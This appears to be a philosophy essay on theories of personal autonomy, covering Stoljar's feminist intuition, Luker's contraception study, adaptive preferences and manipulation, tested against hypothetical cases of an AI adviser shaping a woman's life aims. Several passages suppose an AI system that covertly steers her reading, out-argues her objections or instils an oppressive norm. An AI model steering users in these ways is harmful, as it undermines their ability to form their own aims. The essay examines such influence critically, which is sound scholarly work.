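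Walsh would not fail Mara just for deferring. She argues that a person can autonomously choose deference, even submission, if she is competent and connects the choice to her own values when she begins to defer or as she continues. For example, a busy woman might decide to let a trusted adviser choose her work because she enjoys most kinds of useful work. Mara has made no such decision. She thinks her opinion doesn't count, and a judge would need to find out where that belief came from.

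In the **oppressive case**, Mara's objections complicate Christman's 1991 test. If raising an objection counted as resisting, a student could never autonomously accept a conclusion that she had first argued against. A judge should therefore find out whether the system answered Mara's objections or she ran out of replies and stopped. Frankfurt's test requires checking whether she still longs to paint. Even if she does, she might disown the longing and so restore the harmony he looks for. On Christman's 2009 test, she would judge her old projects by her new measure of a woman's worth, and so would probably approve of having dropped them. Stoljar takes verdicts like these as evidence that procedural tests are inadequate.

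### How a judge can misapply the tests

Momentary approval is easy to mistake for reflective endorsement, particularly given Friedman's low threshold. When Mara first hears about the wetland and says it sounds wonderful, she is reacting to a suggestion. To endorse the aim, she has to consider her desire and whether she wants to act on it, knowing roughly what the work involves. Users gave high ratings to potentially disempowering conversations with Claude, which is a reason to distinguish approval from endorsement.

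Another mistake is to ask the person only about the aim. In the covert case, Mara would say truthfully that she wants to restore the wetland, but on Christman's tests her answer would do very little to show whether the aim is her own. The judge would have to tell her how the system steered her and see how she reacts. On Frankfurt's test the history is irrelevant, so a judge who leaves it out has not misapplied the test, but the test can't detect hidden steering.

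A judge may also ask too soon, while the influence is still active. This is why Christman specifies sustained reflection in a variety of conditions. Waiting would be enough for a brief shift in values like the one Rahman, Sadek and Desai found, but not for the longer-lasting changes Teng and colleagues produced, so a judge should also change the setting. Mara could think about her aim during a month without the system or, in the oppressive case, among her old friends at the theatre. Someone other than the system should tell her the history, because the system could present it in a way that protects its own recommendation.

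These checks take time that some judges don't have. Meyers admits that in hospitals and social work, where staff must sometimes make momentous decisions quickly, trying to measure identification, alienation or a person's overall skill can seem "fanciful if not downright comical". She includes her own account in this. For such settings she recommends Andrea Westlund's idea of seeing whether the person can answer for her choice in conversation. The slower tests are practical for Mara because nobody has to judge her aim quickly.

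### An adviser that builds the skills

Unlike the other tests, Meyers's also offers a way to help someone who fails, because people can learn the skills she lists. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stoljar describes Meyers's examples, which are education programmes about female genital cutting. One invited women to explore their feelings about their sexuality and take their complicated emotions seriously. Another invited them to empathise with women who had developed infections and with the families of women and girls who had died. A third had them imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but came from other cultures. Meyers thinks successful programmes of this kind work by drawing on women's own introspection and imagination.

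An AI adviser could do something similar. Before recommending anything, it could ask Mara which work had absorbed her in the past and how she felt when she stood on the drained land. It could ask her to imagine an ordinary day of work on each project as well as the day she finishes. In the deferential case, it could hold back its recommendation until she had formed a view, even a tentative one. In the oppressive case, the system mainly argued with Mara, and was better at it than she was. A skill-building adviser would also have asked what painting gave her, and might have introduced her to women who are devoted to their families and still paint.

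In an experiment by Chi and colleagues, people acted more often on goals they had written themselves, which gives this approach some support. But helping someone reflect can also influence what she concludes. In Rahman, Sadek and Desai's experiment, chatbots influenced people's conclusions in this way without recommending anything.

The choice of exercises can also steer people. A programme that asks women to picture the deaths that cutting causes, but not what a girl might lose by refusing it, favours one answer. That may be justified when lives are at stake, but it would be harder to justify when an adviser is helping Mara choose between a wetland and a violin workshop. The adviser could steer her towards either one by selecting which lives she imagines. If she sometimes used her skills to reject its advice, that would be one sign that it had strengthened them.

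## Why oppressive norms are said to defeat these tests

In the oppressive case, Mara passes most of the procedural tests, even though she has come to measure her worth by how well she serves her family. Natalie Stoljar thinks procedural accounts are bound to give such results. She argued in *Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition* (2000) that a woman can meet every condition procedural theorists have proposed and still lack autonomy because of the norms she reasons from. Her main example comes from a sociologist's interviews with women who had become pregnant without wanting to.

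### Luker's study of contraceptive risk

Kristin Luker (1975), in *Taking Chances*, asked why middle-class, seemingly well-adjusted women kept having unwanted pregnancies and ending them by abortion. The women she interviewed in California in the early 1970s knew about contraception and could get it. As Rodríguez Apólito (2020) notes in *Limiting Heteronomy*, they were also neither particularly young nor uneducated, so immaturity and ignorance don't explain what they did. Earlier researchers had blamed personality. One account Luker quoted described the typical failure as an "immature, dependent, self-punishing individual" with little desire to control her life.

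Luker thought these researchers had overlooked the burdens contraception placed on the women. *'We view that as contraceptive failure'* (Beynon-Jones, 2013) explains that, in Luker's view, doctors treated an unplanned pregnancy as the main drawback of sex and played down the burdens of preventing one. Hormonal contraceptives had side effects and required regular visits to a clinic. To get them, a woman also had to admit to herself, and usually to a doctor, that she was planning to have sex, and an unmarried woman who planned for sex risked public censure. One woman told Luker that she had felt uncomfortable about seeing a doctor because of her upbringing, and had not wanted the doctor to have her personal information.

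Pregnancy, by contrast, might never happen, and some women thought it could benefit them by proving that they were fertile, showing whether a partner was committed, or pushing him into a stable relationship. Luker granted that the women often relied on faulty information but found them "both reasonable and logical given their own definition of the situation".

Stoljar was interested in that definition of the situation. Lee (2022), in *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression*, lists the norms that Stoljar took from the interviews:

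- women should not have active sex lives
- it is unseemly for a woman to plan for sex or initiate it
- sex before marriage is wrong
- pregnancy and childbearing make a woman worthier
- it is normal for a woman to bargain for marriage by proving her fertility to her partner or his family
- only a woman who can bear children is worth marrying.

Luker thought that doctors, researchers and partners were caught up in the same norms as the women, and that people of goodwill had helped create social arrangements that oppressed women. Nobody had tricked the women into these beliefs, so someone who checked their aims for signs of a manipulator would find none.

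### Stoljar's argument

Stoljar's case against procedural accounts has three premises and two conclusions:

1. The women who took contraceptive risks met the conditions that procedural theorists set for autonomy.
2. Oppressive norms of femininity influenced their decisions.
3. "Preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous."
4. So the women's decisions were not autonomous.
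5. So meeting the procedural conditions is not enough for autonomy.

Stoljar calls the third premise the **feminist intuition**. She offers it as a judgment many feminists already make about such cases, and she thinks a theory of autonomy should explain it.

As worded, the intuition applies even to aims that few people would deny can be autonomous. Oppressive norms influence the feminist who spends her life opposing them, and Rodríguez Apólito observes that solidarity among oppressed people also grows out of their oppression. The premise is more plausible if "influenced by" means that the woman accepts the norm, at least implicitly, and reasons from it.

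Stoljar compares two smokers to show that the norm matters more than the quality of the decision. An adult weighs the risks to her health against the pleasure of smoking and decides to smoke. A teenager weighs the same things but also counts looking glamorous as a benefit of smoking. Onlookers may think both decisions poor, but Stoljar expects them to doubt only the teenager's autonomy. The comparison would be cleaner if the two smokers were the same age, since many people doubt teenagers' autonomy anyway.

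Stoljar argues by counterexample. Her final conclusion requires only one woman who meets the procedural conditions and still lacks autonomy, so she doesn't have to be right about every woman Luker interviewed.

### The five procedural conditions

To support her first premise, Stoljar considers five conditions from procedural accounts and argues that Luker's subjects meet all of them.

Counterfactual conditions, such as the one in Christman's 1991 test, concern what a person would have done if she had reflected. A woman who believes that childbearing makes her worthier would probably see no reason to resist learning this from her family.

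**Coherence** requires her preferences and beliefs to fit together. If she prefers marriage to living alone, and living alone to living with her parents, she should also prefer marriage to living with her parents. Luker's subjects seem to have exceeded this minimum, since Stoljar stresses how thoroughly they weighed the medical, economic and social benefits and drawbacks.

Luker may have made the women's reasoning look tidier than it was. Beynon-Jones reports the anthropologist Heather Paxson's argument that Luker kept the medical profession's picture of people as calculators of their own interests and changed only what they were calculating. According to Paxson, women in Greece long relied on abortion because planning contraception would have breached the norm that women are passive in sex. A norm like that might rule out an option before a woman weighs her options. But even if some of Luker's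 subjects calculated less than she thought, their preferences could still have been consistent.

An **endorsement** test requires a person to approve of her desire, or at least not be alienated from it. The women generally stood by their preferences when they acted on them, and some told Luker that it had all been "worth it". Others were disappointed once they were pregnant, but mainly because things had not turned out as they expected. Paul Benson thinks the attitudes of some women in the interviews show that they were dissociated from their own conduct. If he is right, those women might fail a procedural test and could not serve as counterexamples.

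**Self-knowledge** requires that a person not be deceived about her own motives. Luker's subjects could describe what they had hoped for and what had embarrassed them, including reasons they later thought silly.

The **absence of inhibiting factors** condition requires that nothing interfered with the person's reflection. Nobody drugged, threatened or manipulated the women as they made up their minds. A procedural theorist could reply that their upbringing had already interfered. But every upbringing influences how people reflect, so the theorist would have to explain why this one counts as interference without appealing to the content of the norms it taught.

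### Benson's student

In a 1991 article, Benson had already described a woman who seems to pass such tests. In the passage that Stoljar quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she is an eighteen-year-old college student who excels in her work, has many friends and leads an active, challenging life. Yet she regularly feels bad about herself because she does not have "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and body.

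Benson distinguishes the student, who believes that her natural appearance is deficient and that this lowers her worth, from a woman who wears make-up only because she knows that people will treat her worse if she doesn't. He does not object to make-up itself. The student's upbringing has left her unable to take seriously the reasons for seeing herself differently, though it has not damaged her intelligence.

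Learning where a belief came from may not lead someone to reject it. Benson imagines a woman so unsure of her value apart from men's opinion that she would be content to learn that men's interests had made her this way. She would judge her training by the standards it had given her, and so would not have resisted it. This is a serious problem for Christman's counterfactual test, because the more thoroughly someone's training has worked, the more certain she is to pass.

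But the same is true of good training. A man whose parents brought him up to be honest would not have resisted that either, and he too would judge his upbringing by the standards it gave him. Benson's example therefore shows that the test cannot distinguish bad training from good, but it does not by itself show that the student lacks autonomy. To show that, Benson needs to add that something is wrong with the student's norms or with her ability to judge them. Otherwise, Christman can accept the result, and in 1991 he did accept that people might autonomously desire a subservient life.

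The argument from deep training is weaker in Mara's case because she was already an adult when the AI system persuaded her. Her old standards may still be available to her, and she has friends at the theatre who hold them. But the argument would be stronger if she talked to the system every day for years.

### Had the women internalized the norms?

Elizabeth Sperry (2013), in *Dupes of Patriarchy*, argues that Stoljar concludes too quickly that the women had accepted the norms they mentioned. Women at the time had strong economic and social reasons to marry. A woman might risk pregnancy because she knew that the men she could marry would regard her as a "real woman" only if she proved she was fertile, even if she thought their standard absurd. Sperry calls this external bargaining, because the woman is dealing with expectations she cannot change. In internal bargaining, she is satisfying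 a norm she has made her own.

Some of Luker's subjects don't seem to have been bargaining over femininity. One stopped using contraception because the burden of responsibility kept her from enjoying sex. Sperry sees her decision as a protest against oppressive norms rather than a surrender to them. Sperry distinguishes six ways a choice can be related to desires that oppression has deformed, and thinks the person's autonomy varies among them. Telling which one applies requires looking at how the particular woman decided, and Sperry objects that Stoljar relies on generalizations instead.

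An interviewer could often tell the two kinds of bargaining apart by asking what the woman would want if the penalty disappeared. Suppose her partner and his family convinced her that they didn't care whether she could have children. If she had only been bargaining with them, she would have no further reason to risk pregnancy, but if she had internalized the norm, she would still feel that she had something to prove.

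Stoljar could reply that a woman can accept a norm implicitly, by forming preferences that depend on it, even if she would never state it or agree with it. This is true of some people, but it doesn't answer Sperry in general, since a woman who only anticipates other people's disapproval would form the same preferences. A better reply is that one woman is enough for a counterexample. According to Lee, Sperry accepts that a modest number of Luker's subjects may have lacked autonomy in the way Stoljar describes. Sperry's objection therefore weakens Stoljar's verdict on the women as a group more than it weakens her case against procedural accounts.

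Rodríguez Apólito raises a different doubt, which applies even to women who had internalized the norms. Many of Luker's subjects later questioned whether their decisions had been reasonable. The woman who had not wanted a doctor to have her details later called that reason "silly". Others felt a conflict between what was expected of them and what they wanted, which would be surprising if they could only see the norms as true.

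Stoljar could answer that someone may criticize one sexist norm by relying on another. A woman might regret risking pregnancy only because it turned out to be a poor way to win her partner's recognition, without ever doubting that she needed it. Some women may also have become able to question a norm only after an unwanted pregnancy and an abortion, in which case their later criticism would not show that they could have questioned it when they decided. But Rodríguez Apólito's evidence counts against the stronger idea that internalization is permanent. An interviewer who finds that a woman has accepted an oppressive norm still has to find out how able she is to question it.

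### Theorists who do not share the intuition

Sperry and Rodríguez Apólito dispute Stoljar's description of Luker's subjects, but other philosophers would call many such women autonomous even if it is correct. Uma Narayan warns against treating women who follow restrictive customs as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". In her view, any normal adult chooses autonomously if she has no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and nobody literally coerces her. Benson's student would easily meet this standard. Andrea Westlund thinks women can be freely and authentically committed to norms that subordinate them, provided they are prepared to answer to others for that commitment.

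Diana Meyers makes a similar point about female genital cutting. Some women conclude that tradition, marriage or bearing children matters more to them than bodily integrity. Meyers thinks philosophers agree far too little about values to say that no woman ever reaches this conclusion autonomously.

Stoljar replies to Narayan in the Stanford Encyclopedia that such a thin account overlooks the complex effects of gender norms. Oppression does not usually cause an illness or involve a direct threat, so Narayan's test would rarely detect it. Stoljar grants that a thin account may suit decisions about when the state may interfere with someone's choices. This is a large concession, because a main reason to care whether a choice is autonomous is to know whether others may override it.

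The disagreement weakens the feminist intuition as evidence. If thoughtful feminists reach opposite verdicts about the same woman, a theorist can't reject an account of autonomy just because it fails to match one of them. The intuition might also come from a feeling that someone has wronged Benson's student, or that she deserves a happier life, which readers express by saying that her aims are not really hers. To rule this out, Stoljar has to explain what the norms do to a woman's autonomy in particular.

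### Is the norm false, or can she not see that it is false?

Stoljar argues that a woman who believes motherhood makes her worthier accepts "something false", and that women who have internalized this norm "do not have the capacity to perceive it as false". She concludes that Luker's subjects lacked **normative competence**, the ability to recognise the standards that apply to one's choices and judge by them.

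The trouble could be that the norm is false or that the person can't see that it is false, and either diagnosis could be correct without the other. The first makes autonomy depend on the content of what a person accepts, as in a strong substantive account, while the second makes it depend on an ability. Suppose a woman believes that childbearing would make her worthier, but only because nobody has ever questioned the idea in front of her. Her norm is false, but she is able to find that out, because one good conversation with a childless aunt would change her mind. Another woman learned as a child that she is any man's equal, and she cannot take seriously a suggestion that she isn't. Her norm is true, but if it had been false, she would not have been able to see that.

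Benson pointed out that Stoljar had conflated the two diagnoses, and Stoljar agrees in a footnote to her chapter in Veltman and Piper's collection. The chapter is about whether preferences that people have adapted to oppressive circumstances lack autonomy for that reason. Stoljar adds that on strong substantive accounts, a desire for one's own oppression would be non-autonomous because of its content, but that it is less clear whether a person with such a desire must lack normative competence.

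The diagnoses also require different evidence. A philosopher can use moral argument to judge whether a norm is false without meeting the woman, but would still need to know whether the woman accepts the norm. Judging whether the woman could detect the error requires facts about her, such as whether she has ever changed her mind about a related norm and how she responds to someone who rejects it. The later doubts of Luker's subjects are evidence about their ability to detect the error, but not about whether the norms were true.

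Rodríguez Apólito thinks it odd to call the norms false, since people in the women's communities really did judge them by these standards. But Stoljar can accept the prediction that people will think less of a woman who plans for sex, which was often correct in California in the early 1970s, and still reject as false the value judgment that she is worth less. Sperry's external bargainers believe only the prediction, so they have not made the kind of mistake Stoljar describes.

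The two diagnoses are not equally certain in Mara's oppressive case. The system told her that a woman's worth lies in serving her family, which is false, but it is much less clear that she can't see this. She raised objections at the time, so she was able to question the norm before she accepted it. She may have lost that ability since, or she may only have lacked a good answer on the day. Another problem with the inability diagnosis, central to an objection Lee raises, is that it would also make a man who had absorbed sexist norms non-autonomous.

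### Features that coincide in oppressive norms

Falsity and the inability to detect error are only two of the faults of a norm like the one about childbearing. Several others usually come with them, because oppression restricts people as members of a group, typically to another group's benefit. In an example that Rodríguez Apólito takes from the philosopher Tamara Zutlevics, a candidate loses a job because the chief executive hates the shade of blue of his shirt. This is unjust, but it isn't oppression, because it has nothing to do with his belonging to a group.

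An oppressive arrangement lasts longer if its victims think it is right. Ann Cudd, a theorist of oppression, describes how subordinate groups absorb the beliefs and values of privileged ones without noticing, and come to feel shame or to want what harms them. The norms they absorb tend to be false, because nothing true about these groups justifies their lower position. These norms also tend to lower their opinion of themselves and make it harder for them to imagine other ways of living.

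An AI system can give someone an aim that has only some of these features. The table compares the norm that childbearing makes a woman worthier, as Stoljar understands it, with three versions of Mara's case. Her aim in the open case need not have any of the features.

| | Childbearing norm | Covert | Deferential | Oppressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsity | Yes | No, everything she reads is true | Not about the wetland, but she is wrong to think her own view doesn't count | Yes |
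| Harm to her interests | Yes, when it leads her to risk a pregnancy she doesn't want | None from the project if it suits her | None from the project if it suits her | Probably, since she gives up work she cared about |
| Denial of equal standing | Yes | Not in the aim, though the system manages her without asking | Not in the aim, but she ranks her judgment below the system's | Yes |
| Unjust origin | Yes | Only if the secret steering wronged her | Not in what the system did | The norm comes from an unjust society, but the system means well |
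| Lowered self-worth | Often | No | Yes, before the system advised her | Yes, since her worth now depends on her service |
| Inability to detect error | Yes | She could notice mistakes about marshes, but probably not the steering | She doesn't look for mistakes | Uncertain |
| Lack of alternatives | Often, when marriage is the main route to security | They exist, but the system draws her attention to only one | They exist, but she considers none | They exist, but she now thinks they matter less |

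Luker's subjects have so many features in common with one another's cases that it is hard to know which one prompts the feminist intuition. Small changes to Mara's open case can isolate these features. Suppose the system had misread a soil survey and the land could never hold water again. Her aim would rest on a false belief, but nobody would have treated her as an inferior, and she could discover the mistake by digging a hole. Or suppose the system had truthfully described the dangers of solo mountaineering and she had chosen it after months of thought. That aim might well harm her, but it would not rest on a false belief. Most people would probably still call both aims her own. If they are right, neither a false belief nor a risk of harm is enough by itself to explain what is wrong in the case of Benson's student.

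## Testing whether the reflection was independent

Benson's student seems to pass the endorsement tests, but a procedural theorist can avoid concluding that her aims are her own by arguing that endorsement counts only if nothing distorted the reflection behind it. Gerald Dworkin called this condition **procedural independence**. It rules out approval implanted by a hypnotist.

The condition applies to the person's reflection, wherever the aim came from. A man whose parents bullied him into learning the piano may reflect on it freely at forty and decide he is glad he learned. It is hard to say which influences distort reflection and which merely shape it.

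### Which influences distort reflection?

Dworkin thinks that influences such as hypnotic suggestion, manipulation and coercive persuasion subvert a person's critical faculties. Christman's list includes manipulation, constriction, pathology, and a lack of minimal education or exposure to alternatives. Stoljar collects these conditions in her chapter for Veltman and Piper. She also describes an early example of Christman's, in which a slave stops wanting freedom only because the restraints have worn the desire away. Christman found it implausible that losing the desire makes the slave any freer. He also accepted that someone might autonomously desire a subservient life, so his objection was to how the slave became content.

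Ben Colburn, in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, uses the idea of covert influence to explain why the items on such a list belong together. An influence is covert if it explains a person's preference and she is necessarily unaware of it. Colburn thinks such influences undermine autonomy because she has not decided on the preference for herself. *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (Colburn 2015) extends the idea by counting a preference as authentic if and only if it has no covert explanation.

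The word "necessarily" matters, because nobody knows all the causes of their own tastes. A woman may have forgotten the childhood holiday that made her love the sea, but she could learn about it and love the sea just as much. An influence that has to stay hidden to work is different. Someone who buys a drink because of a subliminal advertisement could hardly treat "a picture I couldn't see made me want it" as a reason for wanting the drink.

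Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed in this way. Stoljar reports an earlier example of Bruckner's, in which a widow gradually stops wanting to share experiences with her late husband and starts wanting to share them with someone new. She never decides to change, yet few people would say that she has lost autonomy. The example is convincing against a ban on all unconscious causes but less so against Colburn, because the widow could probably learn how her grief had faded and still want a new partner.

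### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele's book *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains a well-known case of secretly engineered values. Ann is a philosopher who, through her own choices, has come to value her work above everything else. Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean wants Beth to be as productive as Ann, so he has brainwashers secretly instil Ann's values in Beth and remove any that compete with them. When Beth reflects on her new devotion to philosophy, she fully approves of it. Mele thinks Ann's values are autonomous and Beth's are not, although they now value the same things in the same way.

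Cyr (2019), in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, retells the story with Beth as a student whose professor has failed to talk her out of her hobbies. After the brainwashing, she is surprised that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. But she weighs the reasons on each side before deciding to stay. Someone who watched her decide would see nothing wrong with her reasoning, because the brainwashers interfered earlier, with the values she reasons from.

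Mele explains his verdict by saying that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her mental life and that she now has values she can't, in practice, get rid of. She had no chance to consider the new values before she acquired them, or to defend the old ones. Her new aim, philosophy, is harmless, and the dean has nothing against women as a group. If Mele's verdict is right, an aim can fail to be a person's own even when its content isn't bad and oppressive norms didn't shape it.

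The brainwashers did Beth's thinking for her, while Mara reads, meets people and thinks for months, even in the covert case. So although an AI adviser could take the dean's place, Beth's case shows only that secret influence can take away a person's autonomy, not that Mara's aim fails the test.

### Two models of adaptive preference

Stoljar's examples are **adaptive preferences**, which are preferences that have adjusted to the options a person has. The standard case is Jon Elster's fox, who finds he can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. Stoljar draws two models from Elster's work, and each locates the problem in a different place.

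On the *psychological processes model*, the fault is in how the preference arose. Wanting something unattainable is painful, and an unconscious process relieves the pain by removing the desire. Elster distinguishes this from learning. A farm labourer might resist moving to a factory in the city, but come to prefer city life once he has experienced it. His new preference is stable, while the fox would presumably want the grapes again if someone lowered the branch. Elster also distinguishes adaptation from character planning, in which a person deliberately reshapes her desires to fit her possibilities. If a girl from a patriarchal household prefers housework, she may have learned to like it or may have adapted, and we can't tell which from her preference alone.

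On the *freedom to do otherwise model*, a preference lacks autonomy if the person has it only because her options did not let her choose differently. Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed in an abusive marriage because she thought abuse was something women had to accept. However, a short man who gives up on professional basketball has also adjusted to what is possible. Nussbaum distinguishes the two cases by asking what people have a right to, which includes a life without violence but not a basketball career.

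Joseph Raz's account of autonomy also depends on options. He imagines a woman alone on an island with a fierce animal that hunts her constantly. She makes many decisions, but nearly all are about staying alive, so Raz thinks she lacks the adequate range of options that autonomy requires. Stoljar thinks Vasanti lacks that range too. Stoljar also points out that Raz does not require people to choose well, so someone with plenty of decent alternatives can autonomously become a bullfighter.

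Harriet Baber objects that Vasanti may simply have been sensible, since a home with abuse may be better than life on the street. Stoljar accepts that her choice could be rational for this reason, but denies that this makes it autonomous.

### Does the test need a moral theory?

Stoljar argues that procedural theorists can't rely on Christman's non-alienation test to deal with adaptation. The fox's frustration came from wanting the grapes, so he removes the alienation by giving up the desire, and he passes the test. Procedural independence is more promising because it covers how the preference arose. Stoljar considers women in South Asia who go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more. Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes on adaptive preferences, argues that such women can be thoughtful and committed to their values. Stoljar replies that anyone judging their autonomy must also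 ask whether they acquired those values through coercive persuasion or knew too little about other ways to live.

But the judge has to decide what counts as coercion and how much knowledge of alternatives is enough. Ann Cudd argues that the non-moral facts can't distinguish a hard choice from a forced one. Suppose one man takes a dangerous job because it pays well, and another takes it because a gangster will beat him if he doesn't. Each picks the option he prefers. Calling only the second choice forced requires the judgment that the gangster had no right to make refusing worse. Similarly, defining a minimal education requires a view of what people need to learn. Stoljar concludes that procedural theorists can explain why desires for oppressive conditions are non-autonomous only if they rely on a background moral theory and so give up their neutrality.

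Her argument works better for some distortions than for others. A drug that stopped someone from remembering objections would distort their reflection on any moral view, and so would a stream of false statements. A judge needs standards of good reasoning to recognise these distortions, but those standards don't settle what a person should value.

Missing alternatives are harder for the procedural theorist to handle, because everyone is ignorant of most ways of life. The theorist might say that an alternative matters only if the person would have taken it seriously, given her own values. That would work for Mara, who would have taken violin making seriously, but not for Benson's student, who can't take other views of her appearance seriously. So in cases of deep oppression, the neutral version of the test is likely to pass people whom Stoljar thinks it should fail.

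### Does it matter whether the cause was unjust?

If the test needs a moral standard, injustice is an obvious candidate. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, argues that a preference is less autonomous if injustice towards the person shaped it, even if she endorses it. He rejects tests that judge a preference by its content because any preference could be autonomous in some setting. For example, a woman might go hungry for her husband out of pure love, in a society where nobody expected it. Enoch also thinks that if people used unjust means to replace someone's bad preference with a better one, the new preference would still be less than fully autonomous.

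For Enoch, an injustice can help cause a preference without making it less autonomous. He imagines that someone kidnaps him and keeps him for years in a room with little besides a piano, and that he comes to love playing it. His love of the piano may be fully autonomous, because the injustice of the kidnapping has nothing to do with what he likes about playing. Enoch also thinks autonomy comes in degrees. A preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice was and the more it shaped the preference.

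In a chapter in the same collection as Stoljar's, Christman denies that injustice decides the matter. He compares Abby, the paralysed runner who became a writer, with three other women. Bernice has a similar accident but never adjusts. She turns to alcohol and painkillers and cuts herself off from her friends. Kaew leaves Thailand for what she thinks is a factory job in Japan, and her employers force her to work in a brothel for four years to pay off a debt. She then stays, becomes a manager and helps bring in other young women. Irina suffers the same treatment but never stops hating it and planning her escape.

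Adapting seems to restore Abby's autonomy but to take away Kaew's. Christman thinks autonomy depends on whether a person can act from an identity that she accepts as worth having. He rejects the explanation that Abby adapted to an accident and Kaew to an injustice, because Irina, who thinks of herself as a survivor, suffers the same injustice as Kaew and still seems to govern herself to some extent. On his view, even Kaew could be autonomous if she saw herself as a resilient woman providing for her family and met the other conditions.

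Enoch can agree that Irina's wish to escape is her own, because it doesn't come from adapting to her captors' demands. Her case is a good objection to the idea that living under injustice removes autonomy, which he doesn't hold. Christman and Enoch disagree over a version of Kaew who is proud of providing for her family. Christman might say her preference for staying is autonomous, while Enoch would count it as less autonomous to the extent that injustice had shaped it.

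Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, gives a stronger counterexample. A gay man in a violently homophobic society likes to solve his problems alone. He finds he can't overcome this oppression by himself, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists and over time comes to value collective work for its own sake. Oppression directly shaped this preference, yet it seems to be his own.

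Pettigrew also worries that Enoch's criterion is circular. He imagines a society that gives women caring roles and men self-interested ones, and raises both to want these roles. Whether this society is unjust seems to depend partly on whether its members' preferences are autonomous, but for Enoch their autonomy depends partly on whether the society is unjust. Enoch can avoid the circularity when there is independent evidence of injustice, such as laws that bar women from other work. Without such evidence, people's contentment can't settle either question. Contentment would be equally inconclusive if an AI adviser gave people aims it could easily help them achieve.

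In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Pettigrew suggests looking at how pressure changes a preference. In one example, Holt has never wanted children but has one because of social stigma and a partner's demands. While raising the child, Holt comes to see games that once seemed dull as a way to bond. Pettigrew thinks Holt could fully consent to a second child, since the new preference came from paying attention to the experience of raising the first. By contrast, someone who becomes self-denying to avoid punishment has much less room to make up her own mind. Pettigrew's approach explains the activist's case better than Enoch's criterion does, because the activist learned the value of collective work by doing it.

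### When the cause is benevolent

Good intentions make no difference on most of these accounts. Hypnotising someone into liking vegetables subverts her critical faculties as much as hypnotising her into liking cigarettes, so Dworkin would object to both. For Colburn, a well-meant influence is still covert if the person is necessarily unaware of it. Beth would fail Mele's test even if the dean had sincerely believed that philosophy would make her happier. For Christman, the cause of an aim matters only if it affects the person's ability to reflect and to accept who she is.

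Stoljar's two models can lead to different conclusions about a benevolent adviser. If the adviser leaves someone with many good options, she is free to do otherwise, but the adviser may still have shaped her preference through a flawed process.

An adviser can mean well and still violate someone's rights, so Enoch's view need not be more lenient. *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* argues that even the best cases of nudging are in tension with autonomy. Enoch's criterion is hard to apply to Mara's covert case, though, because he says the injustice can't be the same loss of autonomy it is meant to explain. A judge would have to find some other wrong, such as a lie about how the system chose her reading. If Mara had knowingly agreed to let the system choose her reading for her own good, there might be no injustice.

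In the oppressive case, Enoch can find fault with how Mara's aim was formed without blaming the system. The system passed on the norm in good faith, as a loving mother might, but the norm came from an unjust society, so injustice still shaped Mara's aim.

### What endorsement is worth with a persuasive adviser

A benevolent adviser can also make a person's endorsement less informative. Suppose half the aims Mara might consider would suit her, judged by the values she already holds. On her own, she endorses 80% of the aims that suit her and 20% of those that don't. With a very persuasive adviser, she endorses 95% of the aims that suit her and 90% of those that don't. The table shows the results for 200 aims.

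| | Suitable aims she endorses | Unsuitable aims she endorses | Share of endorsed aims that suit her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 80 | 20 | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| With the adviser | 95 | 90 | 95 of 185, or about 51% |

An aim has a 50% chance of suiting Mara before she reflects on it. The chance rises to 80% if she endorses the aim after reflecting alone, but only to about 51% if she reflects with the adviser's help. With that help, she turns down fewer good aims, but she also accepts almost all the bad ones.

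A well-meaning adviser would try to recommend only aims that suit Mara. If it succeeds nine times out of ten, her endorsement of a recommendation raises the chance that the aim suits her from 90% to only about 90.5%. She will mostly end up with aims that suit her, but almost entirely because of the adviser's judgment rather than her own.

A follower of Frankfurt would reply that endorsement makes an aim Mara's, whether or not the aim suits her, and isn't meant to be evidence. For example, a man with a weak voice may be wholehearted about becoming an opera singer.

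Fit and ownership are indeed different, so 51% is not the probability that the aim is Mara's own. But the figures also measure how much her endorsement depends on whether an aim suits her. Alone, she is four times as likely to endorse a suitable aim as an unsuitable one, but with the adviser she is almost equally likely to endorse either. If she would have endorsed nearly anything the adviser suggested, her endorsement reflects little of her own values.

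Even so, frequent endorsement doesn't prove that anyone has distorted Mara's thinking. An enthusiast might say yes to nearly every project without an adviser. A judge would have to compare what Mara endorses when she has the adviser and when she doesn't.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

Manipulation is on both Dworkin's and Christman's lists, so a judge needs to know whether an AI system can manipulate. The usual definitions require the manipulator to have a certain intention or attitude. According to Robert Noggle, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions depart from ideals that the manipulator accepts, such as the ideal that beliefs should be true and relevant. Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as the vice of steering people too much or towards the wrong ends. Graff (2025) argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that such definitions are hard to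 apply to the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. It is controversial whether companies or algorithms have intentions, and perhaps no individual employee intended the result.

In Graff's example, Alice's social media feed shows her friends at parties until she feels dissatisfied with her quiet evenings, then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets. The algorithm has learned that this sequence gets people like her to click. If her friend Brandon had happened to invite her to the concert at that moment, he might have had the same effect, but he would not have manipulated her.

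Pepp and colleagues, whom Graff discusses, explain the difference without mentioning intentions. They hold that behaviour is manipulative only if its tendency to influence people in that way helps explain why it occurred. Alice's feed meets this condition, but Brandon's invitation does not. Graff thinks this is an improvement, but points out that we often cannot explain why a neural network produced a particular output. He proposes that online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained.

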